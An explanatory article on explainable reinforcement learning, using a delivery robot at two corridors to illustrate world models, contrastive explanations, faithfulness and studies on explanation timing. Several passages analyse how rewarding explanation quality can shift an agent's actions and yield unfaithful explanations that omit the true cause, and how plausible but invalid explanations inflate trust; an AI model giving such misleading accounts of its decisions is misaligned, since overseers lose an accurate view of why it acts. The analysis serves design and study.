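# Explainable reinforcement learning: attaching explanations to an agent's actions and to its world model's predictions

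## Learning agents, world models and explanations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well things went. Over many trials it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have trained agents to play Go and video games, control robots and set traffic lights. In most current systems, a neural network with a great many numerical parameters determines the agent's behaviour, and nobody can tell by reading those parameters why the agent took one action rather than another.

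Explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply reasons for what a learning agent does. Builders of expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s, already thought that a program had to be able to justify its decisions. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, shaped the modern study of explainable AI, and that much of the early work dealt with programs that classify things. Work on learning agents came later. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and found no consensus on how to sort them.

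### States, actions and rewards

The standard description of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a tuple $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$:

- $S$ is the set of states. A state describes the situation at one moment, for instance where a robot is and what it carries.
- $A$ is the set of actions open to the agent.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the transition function, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ at the next step.
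- $R$ is the reward function, which gives a number for each transition.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and fixes how much a later reward counts against an earlier one.

The definition varies slightly between papers, but the differences don't change the theory. Saulières leaves the discount factor out of the tuple, and many authors let the reward depend only on the state and the action, averaging over the next state.

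A state is "Markov" if it contains everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, so that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, treats this as a requirement on how the situation is described, not on the world. In practice, agents often lack such a state. A robot with one forward camera receives only an observation, a partial view of the state, and has to fill in the rest from memory. An explanation that cites only the current camera image may then leave out some of the information the agent used.

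What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The first reward after the action counts in full, the next is multiplied by $\gamma$, and the one after that by $\gamma^2$. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent considers only the next reward. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, it gives more weight to later rewards.

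A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action. The action value, or Q-value, is the return one can expect from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\,\right]$$

Some algorithms learn a value for each action and take the action with the highest value. Others adjust the policy directly, and "actor-critic" algorithms train a policy (the actor) alongside a network that estimates returns (the critic). An explanation of a value-based agent's action can cite the values the agent compared when choosing it, but a policy network alone outputs only probabilities, without estimates of the reward expected from each action.

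### A robot and two corridors

For example, suppose a delivery robot at a junction must choose between two corridors that lead to the same door. The robot receives a reward of +10 for reaching the door and −1 for each step. A slip gives a reward of −20 and ends the trip. The discount factor is 0.9. The short corridor takes 2 steps, with a 10% chance of slipping on the first step, while the long corridor takes 4 steps and is safe.

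Take the short corridor. The first step costs 1 for certain and carries a one-in-ten chance of losing 20, which comes to −3 on average. Nine times in ten the robot is still upright and takes a second step, which costs 1 and earns 10. That reward of 9 comes one step later, so it shrinks by 0.9:

$$Q(\text{short}) = -1 + 0.1 \times (-20) + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times (10 - 1) = -3 + 7.29 = 4.29$$

In the long corridor the robot pays for three uneventful steps and arrives on the fourth:

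$$Q(\text{long}) = -1 - 0.9 - 0.81 + 0.729 \times (10 - 1) = -2.71 + 6.561 = 3.851$$

The short corridor wins by 0.439, and a robot that picks the action with the highest value takes it. (One could also split each total by its source, into arrival, slips and steps, which some agents do as part of choosing.)

The robot's preference for the short corridor depends on its discount factor, which no camera would show. Without discounting, the short corridor is worth 5.1 and the long one 6, so the robot would take the long one. Even at a discount factor of 0.95, the long corridor is worth more, 4.864 to 4.695. The robot accepts a one-in-ten chance of a fall largely because its designer chose a lower discount factor, which makes late rewards count for less. "The short corridor is quicker" is true, but it is a poor explanation of the choice unless it also mentions how heavily the robot discounts delayed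 rewards.

### What a world model is

The calculations above use the fact that the short corridor goes wrong one time in ten, which a learning agent does not know at the start. The agent can try to learn how its surroundings respond to its actions, or it can learn what to do without modelling those responses.

A world model is a learned estimate of the transition function. Given the current state and an action, it produces a probability distribution over the next state. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) write this distribution as $Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. For the robot at the junction, a good world model given the action "short" would assign a probability of 0.9 to the robot being halfway along the corridor and 0.1 to it lying on the floor. Repeatedly feeding a predicted state back into the model with a further action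 produces a rollout, which is a simulated sequence of future states.

The term "world model" is also used more broadly. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to learned simulators, video generators and models that produce observations and actions together, and adopts a definition that covers them all. Zhu also distinguishes models trained on passive video, which learn what tends to come next, from models that also take the action as input, which learn how the world responds to what the agent does. This distinction matters for explanation because only the second kind can be used to predict what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, for example by taking the other corridor.

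Agents that learn or use such a model are called "model-based". They may run rollouts when choosing an action and compare the outcomes, or they may use the model beforehand to train the policy. The best-known system that trains its policy this way is DreamerV3. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) applies it to more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* from scratch, without human demonstrations.

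In DreamerV3's world model, an encoder compresses each image into a compact code, and a sequence model maintains a memory that it updates at each step with the latest code and action. The dynamics predictor uses that memory alone to predict the next code before the next image arrives. A decoder turns the memory and code back into an image, a reward predictor estimates the reward, and another small network predicts whether the episode continues. The actor and critic learn from 16-step trajectories that the world model generates, using the critic's estimate to account for rewards after the last step.

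Two details of this design matter more for explanations than they might seem to. First, the actor never sees the decoder's images. It works on the memory and the code, and the decoder's job during training is to force that code to hold enough information to rebuild the picture. A decoded image is therefore a translation of what the actor works with, and it can lose information. Second, DreamerV3 doesn't look ahead when it acts. It samples an action from the actor without running a rollout. Simulated futures shaped the policy during training, but they were not part of the computation that picked this action. Showing a user a simulated future and saying "the agent went left because it foresaw this" therefore describes the training, at best.

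Agents have since come to depend more heavily on their world models. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in *Minecraft* purely from recorded data. Its policy learned first by imitating the recordings and then by reinforcement learning inside the world model. This approach is attractive for robotics because a half-trained robot can do damage. But the policy gets no feedback from the real environment during reinforcement learning, so it may learn to rely on the world model's errors.

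Model-free agents learn a policy or action values directly from experience. A model-free robot that has tried both corridors often enough will have learned values close to 4.29 and 3.851, but it has no built-in representation of slipping. There can still be predictions to explain, at least in agents that can do many things. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that an algorithm can recover an approximation of that model from the policy. The approximation improves as the agent performs better or copes with more complex goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents less general than the original proof required and to agents that randomise,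 though the model that can be recovered from agents that randomise is worse.

I would not lean on these theorems too hard for the purposes of explanation.

They show that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it in any particular decision. They do not apply to a robot trained for a single delivery.

### Why methods made for classifiers fall short

The obvious way to explain a policy network is to treat it as a classifier, with the state as the input and the action as the label. Existing feature attribution methods, such as SHAP, can then score each part of the input by its influence on the output, and saliency maps show such scores over an image.

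Suppose the short corridor is risky because of a wet patch, and a saliency map of the robot's camera image highlights the patch. The patch may well have influenced the decision, but the map doesn't explain why the robot drove towards the water. The reason involves an arrival two steps from now, another four steps from now, and the discount between them, none of which is in the image. Baier and colleagues argue that attribution can reveal which features influenced an action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the consequences. Gozlan and Goldman (2026), in *SPOTting the Future*, make the same point about traffic-signal control, where the queue caused by a poor choice of phase may appear only later.

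Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, report a further weakness of saliency maps: the conclusions people draw from them are highly subjective. Most claims in the papers they surveyed either offered an ad hoc explanation of the agent's behaviour after someone had looked at the map, or used the map to evaluate an explanation settled beforehand. Attribution is still a reasonable tool for checking whether the robot's network responds to the wet patch at all, though people usually ask a broader question than that.

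Sequences also widen the range of what needs explaining. Besides the agent's action, Baier and colleagues list the learning algorithm and the world model's representation of the environment, including any mismatch with reality. A user may want to know why a robot turned left and why it predicted a dry floor.

### Kinds of explanation

A *local* explanation concerns one action in one state, such as why the robot turned into the short corridor this morning. A *policy-wide* explanation (called "global" in most papers) describes the agent's behaviour as a whole, for example that the robot takes the shorter way unless the floor is very slippery.

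An explanation is *built-in*, or "intrinsic", when it is part of the computation that selects the action. The usual examples, which *TREX* (2026) also gives, are policies in the form of decision trees or short programs. An *after-the-fact*, or "post hoc", explanation comes from a separate method applied to an already trained policy. One common method trains a small decision tree to imitate the policy network. Milani and colleagues caution that people then read the tree rather than the network, which may behave differently in situations missing from the tree's training data.

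The remaining two kinds, contrastive and counterfactual explanations, cause more confusion. A *contrastive* explanation says why the agent chose one action rather than another in the same situation. The robot chose the short corridor because it has an expected value of 4.29, while the long one has 3.851 because it delays arrival by two steps. A *counterfactual* explanation keeps the policy fixed and changes the situation until the action changes. If the chance of a slip had been 15%, the short corridor's expected value would have been only 2.885, and the robot would have taken the long one.

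Papers do not always distinguish contrastive explanations from counterfactual ones. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) calls counterfactuals contrastive by nature, and *TREX* credits them with showing why an agent chose one action over another. The difference matters to a builder because the two require different things. A contrastive explanation needs an estimate of what the rejected action would have led to, so it needs action values or a world model. A counterfactual explanation needs a search through other states. These states are usually required to be similar to the real one, because knowing that a robot would behave differently if the building were on fire does not help explain what it did.

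### Faithfulness and model accuracy

An explanation can go wrong in two largely independent ways. It can lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which it reports what produced the action or prediction, or it can rely on a world model with poor model accuracy, which is the degree to which the model's predictions match what happens.

Suppose the robot's world model puts the chance of a slip at 10% when the true figure is 15%. The explanation "it took the short corridor because it predicted a 10% chance of slipping" is faithful even though the robot is making a mistake, and it is useful because it identifies what to repair. An explanation can also be false when the world model is accurate. For example, a language model added to the robot might generate the explanation "it took the short corridor because it is the safer one" when safety was not the reason. Milani and colleagues warn against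 such plausible but invalid explanations because they can raise people's trust without giving it any basis in how the agent decides.

A strong agent can have an inaccurate world model. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five agents, including DreamerV3, froze their world models and trained a new policy from scratch inside each one. They then tested the new policies in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21. The agent STORM had scored 18.7, but the policy trained in its frozen model scored −21. For DreamerV3, the score fell from −5.5 to −20.9. In the simulated games, balls vanished or reversed direction in mid-flight for no reason. The Pong figures come from one training run per agent, but the gap also appeared in most of the 26 Atari games on which the team tested four of the five agents.

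In that study, the simulated pictures looked consistent when the agents' own policies chose the actions, but failures appeared when an outside policy chose them. A possible reason, which Lu and colleagues tested with mixed results, is that the model only has to be accurate near the agent's current behaviour. This could be a problem for contrastive explanations built on rollouts. Answering "why not the other corridor?" requires a rollout of something the agent does not do, and the model may have had little training on such behaviour.

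## Choosing what carries an explanation and when it is given

Before writing any explanation, the builder of the delivery robot has to decide which part of the robot will carry it and when a person will get it. A policy that outputs only probabilities can't be used to answer a question about slipping. Even a good answer is of little use if it arrives after the robot has fallen.

### Explanations as an extra output

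Let $E$ be a set of possible explanations, which might be sentences, charts or lists of reasons. The smallest change to the policy is to have it return an explanation along with the action:

$$\pi(a, e \mid s)$$

The world model can do the same with its prediction of the next state:

$$\hat{P}(s', e \mid s, a)$$

At the junction, the policy might return "short" along with "this way arrives two steps sooner". Given the action "short", the world model might predict a 10% chance of a fall and add "the floor ahead looks wet". A robot can have either kind of explanation without the other, though a model-free robot can have only the first.

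The formula for the policy does not specify whether the action or the explanation comes first. The robot can pick an action and then an explanation for it, $\pi(a \mid s)\,\pi(e \mid s, a)$, or pick an explanation and then an action that depends on it, $\pi(e \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid s, e)$. Both procedures can produce the same action-explanation pairs with the same frequencies, so one cannot tell from a log of these pairs which procedure the robot used. But the explanation can influence the action only if the robot produces it first.

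Both formulas also assume that $E$ contains something a person can read, and a robot that navigates by coordinates and compressed camera images has no word for "wet". Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, add such words to the decision process itself. Their extended tuple is

$$\langle S, A, R, T, \lambda, \mathbf{C}, \mathbf{O}, \mathbf{t}, \mathbf{k} \rangle$$

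where $T$ and $\lambda$ are their symbols for the transition function and the discount factor. $\mathbf{C}$ is a set of state concepts, and the function $\mathbf{k}: S \to \mathbf{C}$ translates a raw state into them. $\mathbf{O}$ is a set of action outcomes, and $\mathbf{t}: \mathbf{C} \times A \to Pr(\mathbf{O})$ gives the probability of each outcome when the agent takes an action in a situation with those concepts. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with a forest, traps and a monster. A group of yes-or-no classifiers does the work of $\mathbf{k}$ and reports, for instance, that the agent stands next to a trap. The outcomes include reaching the goal and landing in a trap, and the designer can mark each as good or bad. For the delivery robot, $\mathbf{k}$ would supply "wet patch ahead" and $\mathbf{t}$ would supply "arrives" and "slips".

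The agent still trains on the original states, actions and rewards, so the added vocabulary cannot change what it does, but the translators can make mistakes. If $\mathbf{k}$ misses the wet patch, the explanation will leave it out even when the policy network responded to it. If the vocabulary contains "wet" but no degrees of wetness, $\mathbf{t}$ has to give the same description to a puddle with a 10% chance of a slip and one with a 15% chance.

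Van der Waa and colleagues use the vocabulary to describe consequences that the agent simulates. In a pilot survey, they showed 82 people pairs of example explanations and asked which one helped more. People tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave plenty of information to ones about the next action. The researchers point out that the grid was so simple that the next action was usually obvious. They didn't test whether the preferred explanations helped people predict the agent better.

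An explanation can also use a number the agent already has. A non-expert can do little with an action value of 4.29, so in *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) propose that a robot cite its probability of reaching the goal. They estimate this probability by counting how often each action led to success, by learning it alongside the action values, or by applying a logarithmic formula to the action values. In simulated navigation and sorting tasks, the last two methods, which need fewer computing resources, gave estimates close to those from counting.

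Success probabilities would explain the corridor robot's choice poorly, though. The robot takes the short corridor, where its chance of arriving is 90%, over the long one, where it is 100%. The probabilities make this look like a mistake because they leave out how heavily the robot discounts delay. Computing them from the action values would be worse. The logarithm used in that computation preserves order, so the short corridor, which has the higher value, would wrongly be given the higher chance of success.

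### Explanations the agent can read

In these designs, the agent does not have to use its explanations. A stronger design puts explanations into the state and action spaces. The state becomes a pair $(s, e)$, where $e$ is an explanation the agent stored earlier, and the action becomes a pair $(a, e')$, where $e'$ is a new explanation. The agent can then take its earlier explanations into account when it acts. It can also take a step that changes the explanation without moving the robot. For example, the robot might store "short is quicker", replace it with "short is quicker but wet", and then move.

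UMNAI, an AI company, holds a US patent on a design of this type. Dalli, Pirrone and Grech (2022), in *Architecture for explainable reinforcement learning*, place explanations in the agent or in its model of the environment, and propose an "explainable Bellman equation". The ordinary Bellman equation splits the value of an action into the next reward and the discounted value of the best action after that:

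$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \,\right]$$

*Hybrid Agentic Computing*, an article by the company, describes an operator that gives the expected reward of an agent that is in a particular state, holds a particular explanation, takes an action and provides an explanation for it. Written in the same notation, that comes to

$$Q(s, e, a, e') = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s, e, a, e') + \gamma \max_{a', e''} Q(s', e', a', e'') \,\right]$$

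The reward may now depend on the explanations as well as on what happens in the corridor. UMNAI calls a chain of explanation-only steps "introspection". Its other article, *Agents and Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, makes large claims for the resulting agent: it checks its decisions before acting, learns from feedback on its explanations, asks a person for help when an explanation is poor, and uses its world model to eliminate hallucinations.

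UMNAI reports no experiments on any of this. Neither article gives data, and the patent's abstract lists designs without results. The mathematics is sound enough, since pairs of states and explanations can form an ordinary Markov decision process, in which standard algorithms can learn. But experiments are needed to show whether stored explanations would improve the robot's choices or anyone's understanding of them.

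Researchers have also studied agents that model their own reasons. *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz) proposed training an AI system to build a causal model of itself. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) gives a theoretical result that is more useful for judging UMNAI's introspection. It studies a "thought Markov decision process", in which the agent can take "thought actions" that change an internal state without affecting the world or the reward. These thoughts have the same formal role as explanation-only steps, though they need not mean anything to a person.

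Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal policy never takes such a step. If the agent acted only after $k$ thoughts, each thought would multiply the value by $\gamma$, so the agent would do better to take the same action at once. For the robot, one explanatory step before entering the short corridor cuts the value from 4.29 to $0.9 \times 4.29 = 3.861$.

Thinking can still help while the agent is learning. If a half-trained robot would otherwise take the long corridor, worth 3.851, one thinking step that switches it to the short corridor gains 0.01, but taking two such steps would leave it worse off than not thinking. Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with an agent on a line of ten positions whose policy behaves badly in one thought state and well in the other. At first the agent learns to switch thought states before it moves. After four rounds of improvement it thinks only when far from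 the goal, and after ten it no longer thinks at all.

Introspection has a drawback as a source of explanations. An agent that maximises only task reward has an incentive to drop its explanatory steps as it improves, which is when people begin to rely on the agent.

The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, but the robot's can be, so its designer has to choose the reward for explanation-only steps carefully. Suppose someone closes the long corridor and the chance of a slip in the short one rises to 50%. The trip is then worth −6.95. If explanation-only steps are free, the robot can avoid that loss by standing at the junction and revising its explanation forever. If each such step gives the usual reward of −1, revising forever is worth −10, so the robot sets off, though the designer might prefer that it asked for help. The model also assumes that the world doesn't change while the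 agent thinks, which suits a board game better than a busy corridor.

*Iterative Bounding MDPs*, by Topin, Milani and colleagues, makes more modest use of extra actions to produce a policy that people can inspect. It extends the original decision process with actions that choose which feature of the state to test next, and the tests the agent learns to make form a decision tree. Training uses a neural network, but the finished policy is the tree.

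### What the extension costs

Suppose the robot has four actions and 50 possible explanations. If every action must come with an explanation, it chooses among $4 \times 50 = 200$ pairs. If it can either move or explain at each step, but not both, as in Hanna and Corrado's model, it has $4 + 50 = 54$ options. If it can move with an explanation, move silently or explain without moving, it has $200 + 4 + 50 = 254$. Explanations also increase the number of states if the robot takes its last explanation as input, because each original state can then occur in 50 versions. A table of values for the 200 pairs needs $50 \times 200 = 10{,}000$ entries per original state, instead of the four it needed without explanations.

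A neural network avoids the table. It can have one output for the action and another for the explanation, 54 numbers in all. But the action and the explanation may not match. Suppose the robot chooses at random, taking the short corridor on 60% of trips and the long one on 40%, and gives "quicker" as its reason on 60% of trips and "safer" on 40%. If it draws the corridor and the reason independently, they disagree on 48% of trips. The builder can prevent this by feeding the chosen action into the part that produces the explanation, but then the explanation plays no part in choosing the action. Feeding the explanation into the part that chooses the action also works, but then a bad explanation can lead to a bad action.

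Rewarding the robot for good explanations is riskier than any of this, because it can change what the robot does. According to *Agents and Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, UMNAI's agents maximise reward and a weighted score for explanation quality. If $q(a)$ is the score of the explanation that goes with an action and $\beta$ is the weight, the robot picks the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + \beta\, q(a)$$

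The short corridor leads by 0.439. If the explanation for the long corridor scores one point higher, perhaps because "it avoids the wet floor" gives a clearer cause than "it discounts delay", any weight above 0.439 on the explanation score changes the choice to the long corridor. If it scores two points higher, a weight of 0.22 is enough.

The robot took the safe route because the explanation for that route scored better. An explanation that mentions only the wet floor is unfaithful because it leaves out the bonus for good explanations that tipped the decision, even though a supervisor might be pleased with the route.

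Giving the bonus at every step can make the robot choose a longer route even when all explanations are equally good. Suppose each step earns $\beta$ for a competent explanation. The long corridor has four steps, so it earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439$ times $\beta$. The short corridor earns only 1.81 times $\beta$, since it has two steps and the robot reaches the second only nine times in ten. If $\beta$ is above about 0.27, the robot takes the long corridor because the extra steps earn more bonus.

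UMNAI's quality measures would not detect this. They include how deep a causal explanation goes, whether someone can test it, whether it agrees with stored rules and how hard it is to vary without spoiling it. A well-constructed explanation that names the wrong cause could score well on all of them. A developer who wants good explanations without the side effect can choose the action on task reward alone and use the quality score only to select among explanations of that action. The explanation then can neither improve nor distort the choice of action.

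### Using the surveys to find a method

Taxonomies of explanation methods help with different parts of this decision. Milani and colleagues sort methods into those that identify the state features behind an action, those that point to training experiences or to parts of the decision process such as the reward, and those that describe long-term behaviour. This suits a builder who knows which parts of the agent are accessible and wants to see which explanations those parts could support. Saulières classifies methods first by what they explain, whether a whole policy, a particular sequence of events or a single action, and then by how they explain it. This classification is more useful when the builder is starting from a user's question.

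*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) bases its categories on a psychological theory of how people explain causes. In the simplified version that Saulières describes, a method deals with either what the agent perceived or what it chose to do, and with the effects of each. This distinction is useful after the robot falls, when we want to know whether it misperceived the floor or perceived it correctly and chose a risky action anyway.

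The taxonomies differ in where they place some methods. Milani and colleagues put decision-tree policies under feature importance because each branch shows which feature mattered, while Saulières puts them under explanations of the policy because the tree is the main product. A builder who searches only one heading may miss them. World-model predictions fit least well, since none of Saulières's three targets is a world model's forecast, and Milani and colleagues leave out papers that explain only the environment. Someone who wants to know why the robot predicted a dry floor will have to look under headings meant for something else.

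### Before, during and after

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation's timing by comparing $t_E$, when the explanation occurs, with $t_X$, when the thing it explains occurs. The explanation comes before if $t_E < t_X$, during if they coincide and after if $t_E > t_X$. The usual labels are "ante hoc" for before and "post hoc" for after. "Post hoc" causes confusion because it is also the usual name for explanations of a policy that has already been trained. A decision tree that imitates a trained policy is therefore called post hoc even if the robot consults it before every turn.

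When the robot reaches the junction, but before it chooses a route, it has the camera image, two candidate actions and, if it has a world model, a prediction for each action. It has not yet made a decision to justify, so an explanation given then can only describe the two routes and the risk of each. Such an explanation helps a supervisor who can still say no, send the robot the other way or have someone mop the floor.

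*Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) surveys the information that helps a person decide, case by case, whether to accept a machine's recommendation. Some people always accept the recommendation, and others override it by reflex. Knowing that the machine is right 99% of the time does little to correct either habit, because it doesn't show whether the current case is among the 1% it gets wrong. Information about the current case is more useful, such as how far the wet floor in front of a robot differs from the floors it met in training.

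While the robot is choosing an action, an explanation can draw on the action values the robot is comparing. This is the best time to record what produced the action. The choice takes a fraction of a second, which is too short for a person to read the explanation, but a program can read it before the command reaches the motors, while the robot can still do something else. For example, the program might stop the robot whenever the two best actions have similar values. Developers and auditors can read the same record later in the log.

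After the robot acts, the action and its result are both known, so someone can check the prediction against what happened. The trip so far cannot be changed, but the rest may be, since a robot one step into the long corridor can turn round. The people who want these explanations also differ more. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, distinguish regular users, experts and parties outside the system. Whoever finds the robot on the floor wants a sentence, the engineer wants the values and an accident investigator wants evidence. Knowing the result also makes it tempting to explain the result instead of the choice. "It fell because the floor was wet" explains the fall, but the robot would have made the same choice, for the same reasons, on the nine trips in ten when it stays upright.

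An agent can give explanations at more than one of these points. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* presents an agent that plays text-based games, produces explanations as it plays, and then analyses the whole game to explain longer stretches of behaviour.

### Experiments on timing

The best-known experiments on timing used driving simulators and varied when a person heard an explanation, which can differ from when the machine produced it. A car that announces "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead" seven seconds before it turns has already chosen the turn, so for the builder the explanation comes after the choice and before the movement.

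In *Explanations and Expectations*, Haspiel, Du and colleagues (2018) reported a pilot with eight people. Each took four drives: one without explanations, one with explanations seven seconds before the car acted, one with explanations within a second after it acted, and one in which the car explained seven seconds ahead and asked for approval. Average trust was 5.9 when the car explained early without asking for approval and 5.6 in each of the other three drives. With so few people, none of the differences was statistically significant. Cruz and colleagues later misdescribed the study as comparing explanations seven seconds before, one second before and seven seconds after an action, and as finding better understanding with earlier explanations. The pilot's reported measures did not include understanding.

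*Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) reports the full study, in which 32 participants experienced the same four conditions in drives of six to eight minutes, each with three unexpected events. Participants rated their trust in the car higher when it explained before acting than in any other condition. However, the average trust rating across the "before" and "after" drives did not differ significantly from the rating for the drive with no explanation. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly either.

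When participants ranked the four drives by trust, the drive in which the car asked for approval ranked about as high as the one with early explanations, but participants gave it lower trust ratings and judged the car less intelligent. Letting a supervisor veto a robot's route may therefore not increase the supervisor's trust in the robot.

Each condition had its own three events, matched by type but not identical, so some of the difference in trust could come from the events rather than from the timing of the explanations. For example, the car slowed for an oversized vehicle in the "before" drive but had to swerve round a truck that stopped abruptly in the "after" drive. The explanations were also always true and the car always drove sensibly, so the study cannot show whether early explanations help people notice when a car is wrong.

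Inaccurate explanations can make people think less of an agent that performs well. In a simulated driving study with 232 people, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) found that errors in a car's explanations lowered people's ratings of its driving ability, although the driving stayed the same.

People do not always want an explanation, and they disagree about when they want one. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, showed 18 people 38 driving clips and asked them to rate how necessary an explanation was from 1 to 10. Average ratings for each clip ranged from 2.27 to 8.22. Participants mostly agreed about near-crashes, but ratings for the same clip typically spread about three points either side of the average. Surprise seems to be part of why people want explanations. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention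 Robots* (2025) studied a robot that was programmed with explicit goals and plans and helped clean a kitchen. People wanted explanations more when its actions surprised them, and they preferred short ones that gave the robot's intention and the circumstances behind it. By that standard, the delivery robot could say nothing when it takes its usual corridor and explain itself when it takes the other one.

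The most recent experiment, *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), tested silence directly. It put 41 people in the passenger seat of a driverless car in virtual reality. In one version, the car spoke at once about every event. In the other, it spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or said nothing, depending on the event and on whether the passenger was watching the road or using a phone. The researchers fixed these choices in advance, so the study did not test whether an agent could make them itself.

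On a seven-point scale, the selective version reduced perceived interruption from 3.71 to 2.14. Trust was almost unchanged, at 4.95 and 4.96. Usefulness fell from 4.51 to 3.71 because of the events the car said nothing about. When a pedestrian crossed while the passenger was already watching the road, usefulness fell from 4.71 to 2.39. Some passengers wanted confirmation that the car had noticed. Delaying a message worked better than omitting it. In both situations where the car waited, passengers found the timing more appropriate, and usefulness did not fall significantly. Small differences in these ratings deserve some caution, because when an emergency vehicle approached, both versions gave the same message at the same moment, yet passengers rated one as more of an interruption (2.46 versus 1.90).

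Passengers also differed in ways the average doesn't show. The more they trusted automated vehicles beforehand, the more appropriate they found the selective version compared with the talkative one (a strong correlation of 0.79). A robot that explains less will therefore suit people who already trust it, but people who don't may want to be told that it has detected the wet floor.

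## Before the action: explaining what the world model predicts

A supervisor who can still send the delivery robot down the other corridor needs to know what the robot predicts will happen on each route. A robot with a world model can make these predictions by simulating both routes.

### Comparing two futures

In the basic procedure, the robot runs its world model forward under the action it intends to take, then again under the alternative that the user names. It translates the states in both rollouts into words and reports where they differ. Van der Waa and colleagues developed this procedure and supplied the vocabulary of concepts and outcomes for the translation.

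The awkward step is turning the user's question into something to simulate. "Why not the long corridor?" names a route but leaves open what the robot should do if something blocks it. Van der Waa and colleagues therefore don't script the alternative. They add a bonus to the agent's action values for the actions that the user mentioned:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

Here $Q_t$ is the learned values and $Q_I$ is the bonus, and the agent uses their sum to choose an action in its usual way. The long corridor's learned value is lower by 0.439, so a bonus of 0.5 at the junction sends the simulated robot down it. The bonus shrinks with distance from the present state, so the robot returns to its own policy further on. The answer then compares what the robot will do with what it would do if given the bonus.

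A builder should check that the bonus is large enough to change the simulated robot's route. Van der Waa and colleagues calculate the bonus from the difference in immediate reward between the two actions, but it has to outweigh the difference in long-run value. If the first step brings the same reward in both corridors, their formula gives a bonus of zero, and the simulated robot takes its original route again.

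Once both rollouts are described in words, the robot can list what happens only on its intended route, or what is unique to each route. The supervisor might read: "The short corridor has a wet patch and takes 2 steps. The long one is dry and takes 4."

That report leaves out the slip, an easy omission to make. When the world model is probabilistic, van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most probable transition at each step or building a full chain of possible states. The robot stays upright nine times in ten, so the most probable rollout never contains a fall, and it wouldn't even if the risk of falling were 49%. The robot should instead run many rollouts and report how many end badly. With 100 rollouts, the reported risk would typically be off by about 3 percentage points, and with 1,000 by about 1.

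A system can also show a rollout as pictures. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations* (Wenninghoff, 2024) describes a prototype built on DreamerV3, which trains its policy inside a world model. When a user asks about an action, the world model predicts the next state, the policy picks an action for that state, and these two steps repeat. At each step the system also estimates the reward and whether the agent has reached its goal. A developer can watch the resulting video to check whether the agent is heading for the right place.

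The films are blurred, at 64 by 64 pixels, and if the agent walks in a circle in the simulated world, the place it returns to may have changed. This is a serious fault for a robot that has to find its way round a building. Wenninghoff planned a study with developers but reported no results, and did not plan to test whether the films give people false confidence. They might well do so, because a film of a successful delivery is persuasive even though DreamerV3 runs no rollouts when it chooses an action.

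(The question can also run the other way. Singh and colleagues use a reverse world model to estimate what the state would have had to be for the agent to prefer the user's action, which is more useful once the agent has acted.)

### Reading the model's internal codes

Many world models predict compact codes instead of images, so explaining a prediction requires finding out what the codes stand for. A common tool is the probe, a small separate model trained to estimate one quantity, such as the position of a ball, from the code. A probe for wetness could translate the robot's simulated codes into "wet floor at the next step".

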